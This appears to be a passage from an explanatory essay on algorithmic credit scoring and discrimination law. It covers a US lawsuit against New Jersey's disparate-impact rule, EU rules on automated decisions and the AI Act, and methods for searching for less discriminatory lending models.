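The Mortgage Bankers Association sued on September 3, 2026 to block it. Its lawyers call the rule "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation", according to Lee (2026), in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, summarises the complaint:

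- Claimants can rely on national or census figures and need not show that a gap is large or statistically significant.
- In housing and home lending, the business has to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists.
- An interest in diversity can justify a practice on its own, which the association sees as an invitation to consider race.

The association argues that the rule violates the constitution's guarantee of equal protection and conflicts with federal law. No judge had ruled on these claims when Romero wrote, and the description of the rule comes from its opponents.

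The objection to national figures is partly right, because a lender's applicants may differ from the general population. Suppose 40% of Black adults and 20% of white adults nationally fall below a lender's minimum credit score, but the shares among its applicants are 12% and 11%. The national figures would suggest a gap of 20 percentage points when the gap among applicants is only one point. Yet a claimant who cannot see the lender's records may have no other evidence at the start. A court could let a claimant open a case with national figures and then require the lender's own data to decide it.

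Requiring the lender to prove that no better alternative exists puts the work on the party that has the records. But a lender can't test every possible model, so the burden is fair only if a reasonable search is enough to meet it.

### Europe's limits on automated scores

The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision when a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. It must then let the person ask for human review, give their view and contest the result.

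In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A credit bureau therefore cannot avoid the rules on automated decisions by leaving the final approval to a bank that almost always follows the score. Credit bureaus used to argue that they only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions, and SafeRent made a similar argument about landlords in the United States.

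The court's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025) concerned a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The scoring company disclosed little more than that it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The information it disclosed suggested that her credit standing was very good, but her actual score had led to the refusal.

The court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

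This right would help Denise with the first part of her claim, identifying the input that counted against her. She could learn that she would have got the loan if she had lived at her address for two more years. But she could not learn from an explanation of her own score how many Black and white applicants the lender refuses.

### The AI Act's duties and dates

The EU's AI Act could eventually supply some of that missing evidence. It classifies systems used in credit scoring, hiring and several other fields as high-risk. According to Xenidis, companies that provide these systems must examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, and take steps to prevent and correct them. They must also limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning after deployment.

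Public bodies must assess how a high-risk system could affect people's rights before they use it, as must companies that use such systems to score credit or price life and health insurance. National equality bodies can demand the documents that the act requires. If those don't show whether someone's rights were infringed, an equality body can ask the market regulator to organise a test of the system. This could let it measure gaps between groups that an individual applicant could not see.

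These duties are not yet in force. The EU has amended the act to postpone them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for those in products such as medical devices. For now, Europeans have to rely on equality and data-protection law.

Meeting the act's technical standards will not protect a company from a discrimination claim. *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, a student thesis (Deman, 2026), describes the act as a product-safety law that deals with technical bias and leaves discrimination to existing equality law. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's breach had caused the harm.

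### Correcting a model without scoring people by race

US credit law forbids giving a model each person's race and sex, the correction that worked for Coots and colleagues. A lender that set a lower threshold for Black applicants would also be treating people differently because of race.

The search for a less discriminatory model tries to avoid this by using race only in testing. Instead of comparing models one by one, the lender can have a computer look for the one that minimises

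prediction error + *λ* × gap in approval rates

When *λ* is zero, the search optimizes only for accuracy. As *λ* rises, it allows more error to get a smaller gap. The finished model does not use race as an input, so Denise would get the same score if she were white.

The method works when several inputs carry much the same information about repayment but differ in how strongly they correlate with race. In the mortgage example, time in a job can replace time at an address with little loss of accuracy. Without such a substitute, the lender would have to use a much less accurate model to narrow the gap.

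Critics can object that the lender is still choosing a model because of its racial results. Switching to the job-only model leaves the white approval rate at 70%, but about 4 in 100 white applicants would lose approval and about as many other white applicants would gain it. A white applicant who has lived in the same house for twenty years but has just changed jobs might lose approval, and could argue that the lender changed its rule because of race.

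The Supreme Court considered a similar complaint in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where Scalia wrote his warning. New Haven had thrown out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well enough. The court ruled against the city, but said employers may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. A lender that compares models before using one has a better case than New Haven, though the federal agencies' current arguments make that comparison riskier than it was.

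A smaller approval gap also does not mean more accurate risk estimates. The model that Coots and colleagues examined already underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers, and a search that simply raised their approval rate could make that error worse.

European law gives developers more freedom to use sensitive data in testing. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process data such as ethnicity if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, and if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. Sargeant and Magnusson argue that in Britain even a model that takes a protected trait as an input may be lawful, provided it does not treat anyone less favourably because of that trait. That condition would be hard to meet in lending, where a correction that helps one group usually makes credit more expensive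 or harder to get for another.
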